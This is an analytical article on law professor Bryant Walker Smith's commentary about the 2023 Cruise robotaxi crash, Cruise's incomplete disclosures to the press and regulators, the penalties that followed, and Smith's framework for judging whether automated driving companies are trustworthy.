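# Bryant Walker Smith on the 2023 Cruise crash and the trustworthiness of automated driving companies

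## The crash, the permit suspension and what became of Cruise

Bryant Walker Smith is a law professor at the University of South Carolina who works on the regulation of automated driving. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi (a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers on demand) ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Three weeks later California suspended the company's permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Smith commented on the case in the press, in a January 2024 blog post and in answers to US senators in February 2026. His comments matter because he had argued before the crash that the public should ask whether the company behind an automated vehicle deserves trust. The Cruise case is a good test of that argument because a regulator acted on doubts about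 the vehicle and the company at the same time.

Smith has a civil engineering degree and worked as a transportation engineer before his legal career, according to Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, where he is an affiliate scholar. He coauthored the levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 (a human does all the driving) to 5 (the vehicle can drive itself anywhere a human could) that lawmakers and companies in many countries use. Cruise's robotaxis were level 4, meaning they could drive without a human, but only in certain places and conditions. According to his Stanford CIS biography, Smith has also advised cities, states, countries and the United Nations, and worked as an expert witness for the State of California. He writes on his own site, *Bryant Walker Smith*, that he drafted a model law for automated driving and in 2012 taught the first law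 course on the subject. The US Senate Commerce Committee called him as a witness for its 4 February 2026 hearing on self-driving cars, *Hit the Road, Mac*.

### The crash, step by step

Most public knowledge of the crash comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator on 25 January 2024. In the Quinn report, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, retained by Cruise and GM, examined Cruise's dealings with regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, wrote a root-cause analysis that relied on data from Cruise, and the public version is partly redacted. Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had no part in either investigation, combined their findings into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and disagreed with some of their conclusions.

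At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody aboard, was stopped at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Both cars started forward when the light turned green. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver fled. The police later cited both the driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and judged the driver most at fault.

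The impact carried her over the Nissan's hood and roof, and she landed in the robotaxi's lane about 0.8 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the vehicle, had tracked her accurately until the Nissan hit her. After that it tracked her only intermittently, and by the end it detected little more than that something occupied part of the road. It sent braking and steering commands a quarter of a second before contact, which slowed the robotaxi only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The left front wheel ran over her. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact, with the woman underneath.

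The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began pulling over to the roadside, a maneuver meant to clear the lane after a minor collision. After a frontal collision with a person, the system should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Exponent traced the error to the way the software located an impact, which relied on the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. At that point the pedestrian was so low and close to the bumper that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the vehicle and recorded a side impact.

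A mapping error made things worse. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, and stopping there would have satisfied the rule for a roadside stop, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the system tried to find a better place to stop. The harm came from the system's error about the woman's position. The system had also lost its classification of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause because the collision software responded to unidentified objects exactly as it did to pedestrians.

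The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the system neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion, causing one wheel to turn out of step with the others. The system treated this as a vehicle fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after first contact. Koopman, citing the Quinn report, noted that the dragging might otherwise have gone on for 100 feet. Remote operators in Arizona had connected within five seconds, but the maneuver was already under way, and the design did not require the vehicle to wait for them.

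It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman cited Exponent's own stopping calculations to argue that braking immediately when she entered the lane, 21.5 feet ahead, would have prevented contact. Simple arithmetic narrowly supports him. A car braking hard (at 0.8 g) from 18.4 mph needs about 14 feet to stop, which leaves roughly a quarter of a second to react, enough time for a computer but not for a person.

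There is no such disagreement about the dragging. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman named two precautions that could have prevented the dragging: waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or keeping a safety driver in a vehicle still under development. The woman survived with severe injuries.

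### Who regulated what

Three agencies shared authority over Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) oversees the safety of the vehicles. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver on board, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. It can suspend a permit at once if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety.

The California Public Utilities Commission (2024), or CPUC, described its part in regulating automated vehicles as protecting passengers. To carry the public, a company needs the CPUC's authorization as well as DMV permits, and it cannot use that authorization while the DMV permits are suspended. Cruise held the first CPUC permit of this kind. The permit, announced in *CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit*, allowed 30 cars to operate on selected streets at up to 30 mph between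 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., but not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the CPUC approved an expansion after contentious public hearings. A week later a passenger in a Cruise vehicle was injured when it collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Relations between Cruise and the city were therefore already poor by October.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety defects and recalls, but it does not license robotaxi services. Its main source of information about them is a standing order of June 2021, which requires companies to report specified crashes within one day of learning of them and to update the report on the tenth day. The report includes a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Violators are liable for a civil penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

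### The suspension of 24 October 2023

The DMV suspended two permits, for deployment and for driverless testing, and gave two grounds for each. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists all four by the number of the regulation. Set out by subject, they look like this:

| Permit | Finding about safety | Finding about the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation" | Cruise "misrepresented" information related to the safety of its technology |
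| Driverless testing | Public safety required immediate suspension | An act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public |

On safety, the California DMV (2023) wrote in its order on the testing permit that the pullover maneuver had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond properly when a crash involves a pedestrian. In the claim about the vehicles' ability, the DMV was judging a whole fleet from one event, and it worded that judgment as a doubt to be settled rather than a proven defect.

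The DMV wrote that Cruise had met its officials on 3 October and shown them a video that ended at the robotaxi's first stop, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned that the vehicle moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise employees maintained that they had played, or tried to play, the whole video. The DMV argued that the omission was itself a danger because it hindered the department in judging whether the vehicles were safe. It used the word "misrepresented" only in its ground for suspending the deployment permit, and used the milder "failed to disclose" in the testing order.

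As conditions for reinstatement, the DMV asked Cruise for a root-cause analysis, proof that it had tested its changes, and a detailed explanation of why it had not at first shared complete data. A software update could address the technical problems but not the incomplete disclosure.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely, but the company could still regain them. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. Some later press accounts, including Fortune (2024), described the suspension as a revocation.

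### The aftermath

Cruise contracted quickly:

- **24 October 2023:** Cruise stopped driverless operations in California.
- **27 October:** It told NHTSA, which had opened an investigation on 16 October, that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets.
- **2 November:** It filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems. The remedy was a software update that, by Cruise's account, would have kept the robotaxi stationary on 2 October.
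- **19 November:** Kyle Vogt, cofounder and chief executive, resigned.
- **14 December:** Cruise announced that it was cutting 24% of its workforce. Eleven employees with some involvement in the briefings to regulators also left.

Cruise returned to the road on a small scale in 2024. Transport Topics reported in *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* that Cruise had resumed testing in Arizona with safety drivers and planned to do the same in two Silicon Valley cities.

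The penalties took longer, and all three were for what Cruise had reported rather than for the crash itself. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) acted first. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), dated 1 December, ordered Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned for withholding a full account for 15 days and then claiming publicly to have shared information "proactively". Under the CPUC's rules, a misleading omission is a violation even without intent to mislead. Cruise offered $75,000. An administrative law judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, which is 15 days at the $7,500 daily fine in section 5378(b) of the state's Public Utilities Code. Cruise raised its offer to that sum, and the CPUC accepted the modified settlement on 20 June 2024 (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024).

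Claims Journal (2024) reported the amount as the maximum allowable, which is true under section 5378(b). The 2023 ruling had also cited section 2107 of the same code, which allows penalties of up to $100,000 per offense. At that rate, the penalty for 15 days would have been $1.5 million. SFist (2024) reported that the CPUC also rejected calls for an independent investigation, and NBC Bay Area reported that the commission left Cruise's passenger permit suspended.

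Cruise agreed to pay a larger federal civil penalty of $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024. The penalty was based on the 2021 reporting order, which NHTSA enforces through section 30165 of Title 49 of the US Code. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed its one-day and ten-day reports but left it out of both. The first report under the order to describe the dragging came on 3 November 2023. The settlement also required Cruise to follow a corrective action plan and, for at least two years, to report regularly on its operations, software changes, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. While reviewing its older filings, Cruise found four other crash reports that needed more detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injury.

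On 14 November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that it had charged the company with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. This wording closely follows section 1519 of the federal criminal code. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, a safety compliance program and annual reports to prosecutors. The agreement is not a conviction, but prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms during the agreement's three years.

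The three penalties add up to $2,112,500. Cruise paid the injured woman far more, $8 million by SFist's account, in a private settlement.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and fold the unit's technical work into driver-assistance features for its own cars. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition in the robotaxi market, but did not cite the crash. By then Cruise had gone more than a year without carrying a paying passenger in a driverless car.

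## What Smith said about Cruise's candor

From the first week, Smith's comments on Cruise were more about honesty than engineering. On the day of the suspension, The Auto Channel (2023) quoted him as saying that it "could be a big blow to Cruise". In Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023), he called the allegation that Cruise had held back information "far more serious" than how the vehicle had behaved after the crash. He argued that outsiders must rely largely on a company's honesty before its automated vehicle crashes, because only the company has the data and expertise to explain why its system is reasonably safe. An untrustworthy company, he said, does not have "any business testing on our roads".

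That week, Smith said that if Cruise had withheld footage, "the next question is how can we trust anything else you've told us." The Western Journal printed the remark in *Newsom's Robotaxi Push Halted After Driverless Car Strikes, Pins Pedestrian Under Vehicle*. He probably made it to the Los Angeles Times, whose story Jalopnik also drew on for *Cruise Didn't Tell Anyone That A Woman Was Dragged 20 Feet*. A few days later, he told the Associated Press, in a story that Carrier Management republished, that he wanted to know "who knew what when?" at Cruise, and perhaps at GM.

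In October, Smith had little more to go on than the DMV's accusation and Cruise's denial. Cruise insisted that it had "proactively" given regulators the "full video". He therefore spoke of allegations and of what would follow if they were true. He was also unsure about the consequences, and told the Associated Press that the affair might set Cruise apart from less aggressive competitors, damage the whole industry, or produce initial outrage but few prompt changes, which he called a "Tesla scenario". In the Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’* (2023), he expected rivals such as Zoox and Motional to face more scrutiny.

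His comparison with Uber has held up well. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in 2018 after one of its automated vehicles killed a pedestrian. Smith told Route Fifty that the governor's legal authority was unclear, but that Uber "saw the writing on the wall". Cruise likewise stopped driverless service in every market after California suspended its permits, and its owner later closed the business.

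### GM's part and the missing witnesses

The Quinn report of January 2024 answered much of Smith's question about Cruise but almost none of it about GM. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) described the report as independent, but Smith began *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* by pointing out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. He wrote that the lawyers had documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, and that they accepted that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". Yet they also found that Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a written report to NHTSA after consulting GM and at GM's urging. Smith noted that they gave no names, quotations or citations for the conversations with GM.

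Smith was right about the gap. The Quinn report contains little about GM, though what it does contain reflects well on the company. Cruise's chief legal officer asked to see the first NHTSA report on the same day he spoke with GM. When another Cruise lawyer argued that the 30-day report need not mention the dragging, GM pressed again and the chief legal officer had it added. But this happened around the start of November, a week after the suspension, and what GM knew during the preceding month is still unknown.

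Smith also singled out two limits of the investigation. The lawyers were still reviewing documents and might revise their findings. He thought this caveat was prudent given Cruise's own failure to correct itself. Some employees and contractors were unavailable for interviews, partly because of Cruise's layoffs, though Quinn Emanuel did not consider those interviews essential.

That is hard to accept on the question of what Cruise's staff knew on the night of the crash. The lawyers could not interview some people, including four contractors who had been at the scene and two remote operators. According to Cruise's own notes from an earlier interview, one operator said that you could "see and hear the bumps", and the other saw the car "already pulling over to the side".

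Smith did not mention that the lawyers interviewed nobody from the regulators, another limit that matters as much. They collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors. But where a Cruise employee and an official remember a meeting differently, the lawyers questioned only the employee.

### When the press statement became a lie

Smith's main charge concerned the public. The "undeniably egregious part", he wrote, had always been Cruise's failure to tell reporters, and through them the public, the whole truth. He added that "at some point along the timeline, this became intentional". The records in the Quinn report narrow that point down to a few hours on the night of 2 October and the following morning:

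- 10:04 p.m.: Cruise produces a 21-second clip to show reporters. It shows the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging.
- 12:16 a.m.: Communications staff draft a line for reporters stating that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".
- 12:53 a.m.: Cruise posts its press statement, which does not mention the pullover maneuver.
- 3:45 a.m.: The director of systems integrity writes in an internal channel, with 77 employees present, that the car drove on for another one or two car lengths. A colleague asks whether the pedestrian was underneath, and he replies that he believes so.
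- 6:00 a.m.: More than 100 employees attend a crisis meeting that covers the dragging.
- 6:28 a.m.: A 45-second video that shows the dragging becomes available to staff.
- 6:45 a.m.: Senior leaders discuss whether to amend the press statement and decide to leave it alone.

One contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood and partly understood what had happened, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone in the leadership knew that night. On this record, the 12:53 statement was incomplete but honest when Cruise posted it, and it became what Smith called "a lie by omission" after the 6:45 meeting. A lie by omission, in this sense, is a statement that its maker leaves standing after learning that it is incomplete. The maker need not have meant to deceive anyone at the start, because the fault lies in the later decision to leave the statement standing. The missing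 fact must also be important enough to change what the audience believes, as this one plainly was.

One participant recalled the leaders reasoning that Cruise "would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". The vice president of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories. In a message between two other employees, one described the leadership as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

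Cruise staff went on showing the short clip to CBS News, SFGate and others, and kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a "complete stop." CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of that line. Quinn Emanuel called it inaccurate. The car did stop for an instant, so the line can be defended literally, but no reader would have understood it that way.

On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked whether the robotaxi had dragged the woman, as a San Francisco politician had told him, and Cruise chose not to reply. Cruise dropped the "complete stop" line on 13 October, after one of its lawyers objected to it. It described the dragging publicly on 24 October, in a blog post published 21 minutes after the DMV sent its suspension order.

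Cruise had a real grievance on the night of the crash. Early news stories and a fire department statement mentioned no other car, and the company had footage showing that a human driver in a Nissan had hit the woman first. Jalopnik printed Cruise's later explanation that it had also wanted to give officials the information they needed to catch that driver. These were good reasons to release what it knew about the Nissan, but they didn't justify leaving out what the robotaxi did next. A full account would have corrected the early stories just as well.

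The communications chief also argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith replied that the company had already shared something. Even if a company has no duty to brief reporters about a crash, it is responsible for the impression it gives them once it does, and Smith's charge depends only on that responsibility.

Smith was more lenient toward Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, than the record supports. He wrote that the Quinn report did not expressly implicate Vogt in the decision not to correct the statement, although it recounted Vogt's earlier instruction that nothing go to the media without his approval. But the report places Vogt in the discussion about amending the statement. The technology writer Dan Luu was more blunt in his notes on the report. He summarized its timeline entry for the 6:45 meeting as saying that Vogt and the communications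 chief considered sharing the full video with the media or changing the statement, and decided "to do neither".

### What each agency saw

Smith made his charge about the public "regardless of what happened" between Cruise and government agencies. That was prudent, because the evidence about the agencies is much more mixed. The Quinn report gives this picture:

| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | When the audience had the full video |
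|---|---|---|
| Mayor's Office | The full video, with connection problems; Cruise did not raise the dragging | Unclear how much its adviser saw on 3 October |
| NHTSA | The full video, which kept freezing or blacking out; Cruise did not raise the dragging | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | In dispute: either the full video or one that ended at the first stop; Cruise did not raise the dragging | 13 October |
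| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered to show the video | 19 October |
| City police, fire and transit agencies | The full video, without technical problems; Cruise confirmed the movement when officials asked | At the meeting on 3 October |
| Reporters | The 21-second clip | Cruise never showed it to them |

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video in its meetings with officials, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. The connection trouble came from one employee's home internet, and messages from the time support this explanation. Just after the DMV meeting, he apologized to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues". Before the NHTSA meeting, staff had chosen the full video so nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball", and they had prepared an answer about why the car moved. They also sent NHTSA the whole video that afternoon,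 which would have been odd if they were hiding the dragging from the agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials, and that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

Whether the DMV saw the full video is less clear. The officials recalled that they had not, and one Cruise employee at the meeting had the same recollection. Cruise's agenda for the meeting linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. On 13 October, when Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, an official asked what had happened to the "9 camera view" from the earlier meeting. That could mean either the full video or the 12-second clip, which also had nine camera views according to Luu's notes.

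Quinn Emanuel thought the argument over the footage was beside the point, because nobody at Cruise had told the DMV that the car dragged the woman. On 16 October a Highway Patrol official similarly told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer information to officials. At the NHTSA meeting, someone remarked that a car should never move while a person is trapped under it, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that its car had already done so. Those present disagree about who made the remark first, and it was probably about the rescue.

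City officials saw the video clearly, noticed the second movement and asked about it, and Cruise answered truthfully. After the DMV meeting, however, a Cruise deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved", according to Luu's transcription of the message. Two people also gave Quinn Emanuel secondhand accounts of an attendee's relief, one of which included the words "we dodged a bullet".

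These messages weaken Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent. A presenter can honestly expect a video to inform an audience, but once the presenter's colleagues realize it has not, staying silent is a choice. Smith did not take his argument this far, but by the definition that fits the press statement, the DMV briefing also became a lie by omission when a Cruise lawyer saw that the officials had missed the dragging and the company did not tell them.

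### What the federal admission changed

Ten months after Smith's post, Cruise admitted the federal charge, including its element of intent. The admission concerned a written crash report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel had treated the problem with that report as a failure of supervision. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. He later filed the ten-day report, which stated "no updates", without having a lawyer review it. Some employees also believed the form covered only the collision, although its instructions call for "post-crash details".

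However, the deputy general counsel had to approve the one-day report, and according to Luu's notes, she did. That same morning, while preparing to brief NHTSA, she had called the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue candidly". The paralegal's ignorance therefore explains why the draft omitted the dragging, but not why the omission wasn't corrected during review.

Cruise's admission supersedes Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish intent, but only for Cruise's dealings with NHTSA. Because the admission is the company's, it does not show what any particular employee intended, and it does not resolve the dispute with the DMV. The false report went to a regulator, while Smith's main charge concerned the public, so the admission does not prove that charge either. The CPUC penalty came closer to supporting it because the penalty partly concerned a public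 claim, but that claim was about Cruise's dealings with the commission. None of the three penalties was for telling the public that the car had stopped. The internal messages from 3 October are still the best evidence for Smith's charge.

In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) gave three senators Cruise as an example of several companies that had been "at best, sloppy" with safety-critical data, and cited the prosecutors' announcement. He defined lying as "intentionally concealing, manipulating, and misrepresenting information", but he introduced Cruise with the milder word "sloppy". This was also milder than his 2024 post, though "at best" allows that the conduct may have been worse than sloppy.

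His summary of the facts was also less precise. He wrote that Cruise had shared a video with regulators and some journalists but had neither shown nor mentioned the dragging. That is true of the journalists, but it is disputed whether it is true of the DMV. His summary also omits that NHTSA had the full video within a day of the crash, and that city officials watched it and discussed the car's movement with Cruise that same afternoon.

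### How Smith divides the blame

Smith also did not want the story reduced to Cruise's dishonesty. At the end of his 2024 post, he worried that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" had become shorthand for the event, which he called "as unjustifiably incomplete as Cruise's own initial public statement". The shorthand omits the driver who hit the woman first and fled, just as Cruise had omitted what its robotaxi did after the impact.

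Smith called the injury tragic and the automated driving system's failure concerning. He reserved "outrageous" for human conduct: Cruise's attempt to hide the failure from the public, the Nissan driver's flight from the scene, and Americans' acceptance of a transport system that kills tens of thousands of people a year while other rich countries have made their roads far safer.

A critic could fairly answer that the shorthand captures what was new about the crash. Hit-and-run driving is an old problem, while the dragging exposed a flaw in software that Cruise was running across a fleet. Cruise also defended itself by blaming the human driver. In a last call to the DMV's director on 24 October, Vogt asked whether the state really wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident". Smith's version, unlike Vogt's, includes the company's cover-up.

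His later work also makes it harder to rank the software's failure below the company's conduct. In his 2026 answers, Smith treats companies as the "drivers" of their automated vehicles, acting through both their machines and their employees. On that view, Cruise was responsible as the driver for the dragging, and also for what it told people afterward.

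## Being trusted and being trustworthy

By one participant's account, Cruise's leaders did not correct their press statement on 3 October because doing so would damage the company's credibility, so they were less honest in order to protect a reputation for honesty. Smith saw a similar confusion between being trusted and being trustworthy in how people discussed the aftermath. On 14 November 2023, Cruise (2023) announced that it was also halting its supervised and manually driven cars, about 70 vehicles, and called the pause "a further step to rebuild public trust". Quinn Emanuel wrote that Cruise needed to "restore trust and credibility", and the New York Times also wrote of rebuilding trust. In his January 2024 post, Smith asked, "Can we please stop saying this?"

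Smith objected to the word "rebuild" for two reasons. It implies that Cruise once had the public's trust and lost it. It also blurs the difference between trust, which is what the public feels toward a company, and trustworthiness, which is whether the company's conduct deserves that trust. Smith wanted people to ask instead, "What must Cruise do to earn trust?"

His first reason is only half right, because Cruise did have some trust, though it may not have earned it. The company was already in trouble by August 2023, when one of its cars got stuck in wet concrete, as the Los Angeles Times' *The robotaxi revolution is here* (2023) recounted, and another collided with a fire truck. Companies were also running robotaxis in cities "without residents' explicit consent", according to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023). But regulators had trusted Cruise enough to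 issue its permits and, in August, to approve its expansion. Even critics of the industry thought there was trust to lose. A month before the crash, Widen and Koopman (2023) warned in *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology* that a "Robber Baron business philosophy" could erode trust in the technology before it had proved itself.

The distinction between perception and conduct is more important, because a company may lose trust by doing the right thing and admitting a failure, or gain trust it doesn't deserve through good advertising. According to the abstract of PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust*, companies cultivate trust partly so that they can manage testing and deployment without interference from regulators.

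Philosophers distinguished being trusted from being trustworthy before Smith did. Onora O'Neill describes trust as built on trustworthiness, according to the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*. In *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, Kirby, Kirton and Crean (2018) argued that companies have no general duty to be trustworthy, because customers in a fair market can take their business elsewhere, but that the duty arises in special circumstances, such as when people have no choice about dealing with the company. By that reasoning, a robotaxi company owes trustworthiness to pedestrians even more clearly than to its passengers, because pedestrians don't choose to share the street with its software.

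### Smith's definition

Smith sets out his definition in full on his website, in Law of the Newly Possible's *The Trustworthy Company*. It has three parts, each with three elements. A trustworthy company does the following:

- It shares its safety philosophy, which means explaining
  - what it is doing,
  - why it thinks this is reasonably safe, and
  - why the public can believe the explanation.
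- It promises the public that
  - it will market only what it reasonably believes to be safe,
  - it will be candid about its limitations and failures, and
  - it will make things right when it fails.
- It keeps the promise by
  - managing public expectations appropriately,
  - supervising the product throughout its life, and
  - mitigating harm promptly, fully and publicly.

Smith developed this idea years before the Cruise crash. *Two New Year's resolutions for developers of automated vehicles* (Smith, 2016) asked each developer for a "public safety case", a candid account of how it defines reasonable safety, how it will satisfy itself that its system is reasonably safe, and how it will keep doing so over the system's lifetime. By June 2019, when he spoke in Ottawa (Smith, 2019), he had the three-part definition and was citing a forthcoming article called "The Trustworthy Company".

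In another talk, *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith argued that "Does the public trust this technology?" was the wrong question because people are fickle, what they say differs from what they do, and marketing will sway them. He told regulators to look for early breaches of trust, such as hyperbolic claims, misrepresented evidence, failure to update technologies, exploitation of the litigation process and forced confidential settlements.

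Smith applied the same standard to public officials. Stanford CIS's *Agency Might Have Overstated Tesla Autopilot's Safety Impact* quotes him as saying that "the lesson here is a need for candor". He wanted companies, regulators and politicians to say what they were doing, why they thought it was safe and why anyone should believe them, which are the three elements of his safety philosophy. In Stanford CIS's *What the autonomous vehicles industry should learn from the Boeing 737 Max*, he similarly suggested asking whether we trust the regulators as well as the companies.

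In February 2026 Smith cited the article as forthcoming in volume 115 of the Georgetown Law Journal, and it was still forthcoming in April. In October the latest issue listed was the June issue of volume 114 (Georgetown Law Journal, 2026). The article's argument is known mainly from Smith's talks, the outline on his website, his Senate testimony and two passages he quoted to senators. One passage explains what it means to share a safety philosophy, the other is about arbitration, and neither mentions Cruise.

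### Cruise's conduct, element by element

Smith has applied his standard to Cruise only in part, mainly on candor about failures. In 2024 he limited the charge to what Cruise told reporters and the public. In *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), he and Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, widened it, writing that Cruise had misled the public "by misleading reporters and regulators". Cruise's federal admission supports the broader charge only for NHTSA.

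Cruise's later conduct counts in its favor here. It paid for an investigation of its own behavior and released a report full of embarrassing internal messages. Smith gave it slightly too little credit. Cruise had announced in November 2023 that the review would cover its interactions with "law enforcement, regulators, and the media", but Smith thought Cruise had not asked Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with reporters, and he praised Quinn Emanuel for doing so anyway.

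Smith has suggested how to judge whether a company manages expectations well, though he has not judged Cruise on this in detail. *How Reporters Can Evaluate Automated Driving Announcements* (Smith, 2020) tells journalists to ask whether a developer has kept its earlier promises and how many people monitor its vehicles remotely. Both questions would have been awkward for Cruise. Smith and Wansley cite a 2014 news story about Cruise, "Hands-Free Driving for $10,000", as an early example of a company claiming it would sell automated vehicles to individuals. They also cite reports from November 2023 that Cruise's robotaxis needed remote assistance every four to five miles and that the company employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

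Frequent requests for help may be a sign of caution and are not in themselves a fault. They would be a failure to manage expectations only if Cruise had let the public believe that its cars drove without human help, and there is little evidence that it did. The "complete stop" statement is a much clearer failure, because it led people to believe the software had handled the emergency correctly.

Cruise's account of the recall is harder to judge. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or between one and ten times per 100 million miles. All US driving produces about 1.33 fatal collisions over the same distance, according to the federal figure that Smith and Wansley use. The two rates measure different harms, so they aren't directly comparable, but Cruise's covers only a single fault in a single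 maneuver.

The recall also bears on whether Cruise supervised its product properly, another element that Smith has not applied to the company in detail. Cruise wrote a software update, installed it on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on its driverless cars before they returned to service. It also announced a search for a chief safety officer and an outside assessment of its safety culture. These steps were sensible but late. Many employees knew about the dragging on the morning of 3 October, yet Cruise kept carrying passengers in driverless cars until California intervened three weeks later.

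Smith and Wansley point out that a company in that position may introduce new errors if it hurries an update, and deprives people of transportation they may need if it suspends service. Cruise could reasonably have believed that the fault was too rare to justify stopping the whole fleet, but it couldn't reasonably make that decision for the public while the public still thought the car had stopped and not moved again.

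In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) gave senators more detail about how he expects companies to mitigate harm. He said that after a failure, a company should explain what went wrong, what it is doing about the actual harm, how it is reducing future risks, and what it has learned more broadly. He contrasted this with companies that simply insist their system is safe because they have fixed the issue.

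By these standards, which Smith did not apply to Cruise point by point, the company did best on future risks. It explained the technical failure in January 2024, nearly four months after the crash, though with much of the detail blacked out. It also went beyond fixing one fault by starting internal reviews of its safety governance, engineering, transparency and community relations. It was much less forthcoming about the person it had hurt. In its November announcements, Cruise referred to "the October 2 incident" several times but never mentioned a pedestrian or apologized. It did express remorse in January, when an Axios headline quoted it as "deeply remorseful".

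Smith does give companies credit for explaining themselves, including Cruise's competitor Waymo. In December 2025 a power outage disabled traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis added to the gridlock because its remote staff could not keep up with requests for help. Smith credited Waymo with publicly explaining what had happened and what it was changing, but criticized it for writing of "an event of this magnitude" when the outage had affected only part of one city. He was more disappointed by how little other companies had learned from Cruise. He had assumed that they would all redesign their vehicles to detect what was underneath them, but Waymo's cars later killed a cat and then a dog in circumstances that suggested Waymo had not done so.

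### The redacted engineering report

Cruise released Exponent's root-cause analysis with whole paragraphs, figures and even acronyms blacked out. Smith cited a sentence about how many exterior views the car's cameras could capture, with the number removed, and asked what Cruise could possibly gain by hiding how many cameras it used. He accepted that the analysis probably contained proprietary information that competitors would like to see. "But so what?" he wrote. He thought the redactions showed Cruise "arrogantly deciding what the public deserves to know" and were "certainly not the mark of a trustworthy company".

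There is a reasonable case for Cruise's redactions. The company had spent years developing its technology in a competitive market, and a trade secret loses its legal protection once its owner publishes it. Lawyers often redact by category, which removes trivial details along with valuable ones. Redacting also differs from the omission in the press statement because readers can see that something has been blacked out, whereas they had no way to know that Cruise had left the dragging out of its statement. Koopman could still use the redacted analysis to reconstruct the crash and dispute Exponent's view that it may have been unavoidable.

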